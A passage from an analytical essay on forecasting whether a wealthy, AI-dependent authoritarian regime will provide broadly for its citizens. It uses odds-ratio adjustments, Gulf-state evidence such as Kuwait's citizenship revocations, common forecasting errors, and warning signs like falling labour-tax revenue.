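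Eibl and Hertog's results suggest that the ratio is below one, but not how far below, because they estimated an average gain in school enrolment, not the chance that a regime provides broadly. The multiplier for wealth is even less certain because it relies on the argument that a very rich ruler who cares slightly about people can support them cheaply. It should be 1 if the ruler has unlimited uses for money.

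| | Wealth ×1 | Wealth ×2 | Wealth ×5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing threat ×1 | 50% | 67% | 83% |
| Missing threat ×1/3 | 25% | 40% | 63% |
| Missing threat ×1/6 | 14% | 25% | 45% |

The forecast rises from 40 to 67 percent if the missing threat does not matter, and falls to 25 percent if wealth does not matter. The judgement about threats moves the forecast more, so people who disagree about this regime should first discuss whether rulers provide for people mainly out of fear. How they count the Gulf matters about as much, because it changes the starting probability. With the same two adjustments, a starting probability of 40 percent gives a forecast of 31 percent, and one of 70 percent gives 61 percent.

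#### Why the factors are not independent

Multiplying the two ratios is correct only if the ratio for wealth describes regimes that already lack a movement:

*final odds = starting odds × ratio for no movement × ratio for wealth among regimes with no movement*

A ratio based on the Gulf would probably be too high, because the rich rulers there had also been frightened. Fear gives rulers a selfish reason to share a large income. Without it, they share only if they care about people. If greater wealth multiplies the odds by only 1.2 when there is no threat, the forecast falls from 40 to 29 percent.

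Paine (2016) argues in *Rethinking the Conflict “Resource Curse”* that oil wealth prevents center-seeking civil wars. Wealth may therefore also be the reason there is no threat, in which case the two adjustments have a single cause.

Automated policing creates a similar problem. If it prevents a movement from forming, the 1/3 already includes much of its effect. Halving the odds again because machines do the policing, which would reduce the forecast from 40 to 25 percent, would then count much of that effect twice.

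#### The other outcomes for the same regime

None of the ten states is free, but the sample is too small to conclude that the chance of freedom is zero. A common rule for small samples adds one success and one failure to the count. Counting the Gulf states as 1.7 cases gives 5.7 cases in total, so the rule puts the chance at 1/7.7, or 13 percent. The invented regime's chance of becoming free is probably lower, because it is already a one-party state with no organised opposition.

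Physical safety is harder to forecast. With no movement to crush, the government might use little violence, but the studies of oil and repression are too inconclusive to justify a precise estimate.

Some of today's citizens may lose their citizenship within 15 years. Kuwait has withdrawn the nationality of about 5 percent of its citizens in less than three years. If the invented regime removed 5 percent of its remaining citizens every three years, 23 percent would have lost their status after 15 years. A citizen chosen at random today would then have about a 31 percent chance of receiving broad provision as a citizen (0.40 × 0.77). Kuwait may well stop, so this is a pessimistic case rather than a prediction. Foreign residents need a separate forecast, and their chance of broad provision should be much lower if machines can do their jobs.

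### Common mistakes

Forecasters often rely on Norway or Equatorial Guinea alone. A forecast that names one or two countries without counting how many others had the same outcome is a warning sign. Adding more countries does not help if they all treated their people well or all treated them badly. Irwin and colleagues claim general poverty and name three states as support, but the claim is wrong for two of them. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* names only successful funds.

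Some forecasts confuse welfare with freedom. They typically predict something like "good outcomes for citizens" but give evidence about only hospitals or only elections. The two don't always go together, since people in Timor-Leste are much freer than people in the Emirates but can expect to live 15 years less.

The mistake of applying an average effect to one country is harder to spot, because the average itself may be correct. An average gain of 15 points in enrolment could mean that every country gained 15, or that half gained 30 and the rest gained nothing. A forecast that quotes the average without the spread between countries has probably made this mistake. Ross notes that researchers now pay more attention to why oil states differ, but many proposed explanations overlap so closely in the data that they are hard to separate, so choosing the one that fits a particular country does not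 solve the problem.

It is also a mistake to assume that a government that became generous under threat will stay generous once the threat is gone. The risk that cuts would provoke opposition protects welfare programmes much less if a government can stop opponents from organising. Forecasters who cite Oman's decades of services therefore need to check whether Omanis could still have rebelled during that time.

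### Signs to watch in real states

The Gulf monarchies may provide some of the earliest evidence. *AI, the Gulf, and the US* (Soliman, 2026) describes their large investments in AI as a hedge against declining oil income and potentially a new foundation for their power. They already need little tax from citizens, so the first changes are more likely to involve soldiers, officials and entitlement than taxes. In diversified economies, taxes are also worth watching.

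Kulveit and colleagues write that citizens contribute to a state through taxes, the security forces and the legal system. The first three signs below draw on these.

| What to watch | Worrying change | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of revenue from taxes on labour | Falls for years while total revenue grows | A tax cut or a shift to sales taxes |
| Soldiers and police | Machines replace people who could refuse orders | Fewer young people to recruit |
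| Courts | Judges lose the power to review government decisions | An attempt to clear a backlog |
| Entitlement to benefits | New or vaguer grounds for losing citizenship or support | Action against real fraud |
| Opponents | Courts jail people for organising peacefully | None that should reassure a forecaster |

The share of government revenue from labour taxes is more informative than the share from corporate taxes, which can rise simply because companies have had a good year. But the labour-tax share can fall because a government has chosen to tax wealth or pollution instead, so forecasters should also check whether wages are shrinking as a share of the economy. They also need to know how much income comes from AI. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* recommends that companies separately report domestic AI revenue, payments for cloud services and royalties for access to models.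 A government that stopped publishing such figures would make its dependence on AI much harder to measure.

Broad indexes can miss changes in entitlement. Freedom House lowered Kuwait's freedom score by only one point in 2025, from 31 to 30, during the country's campaign to revoke citizenship. It deducted the point on its question about freedom of movement. The laws were more revealing. One that took effect in late 2024 stopped foreign wives from gaining citizenship through marriage and gave the government more grounds for revoking it. Another, from January 2025, allowed the deportation of foreigners when "necessary for the public interest, security, or morals".

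In April 2025 a Kuwaiti appeal court ruled in the cases of five former members of parliament and two former candidates convicted over their opposition to the dissolution of parliament. Five of the seven received prison terms of two to four years. These cases are evidence about freedom and about whether a movement could form, but they do not show that the government is about to cut health care.

A forecaster can use such signs to update the odds of broad provision. A sign that is twice as common before neglect as before broad provision halves those odds, which lowers the invented regime's probability of broad provision from 40 to 25 percent. Several signs that come from the same crackdown should count as little more than one. Child mortality and life expectancy are better evidence of how people fared, but they respond slowly and the estimates are often years out of date, so they give little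 early warning.
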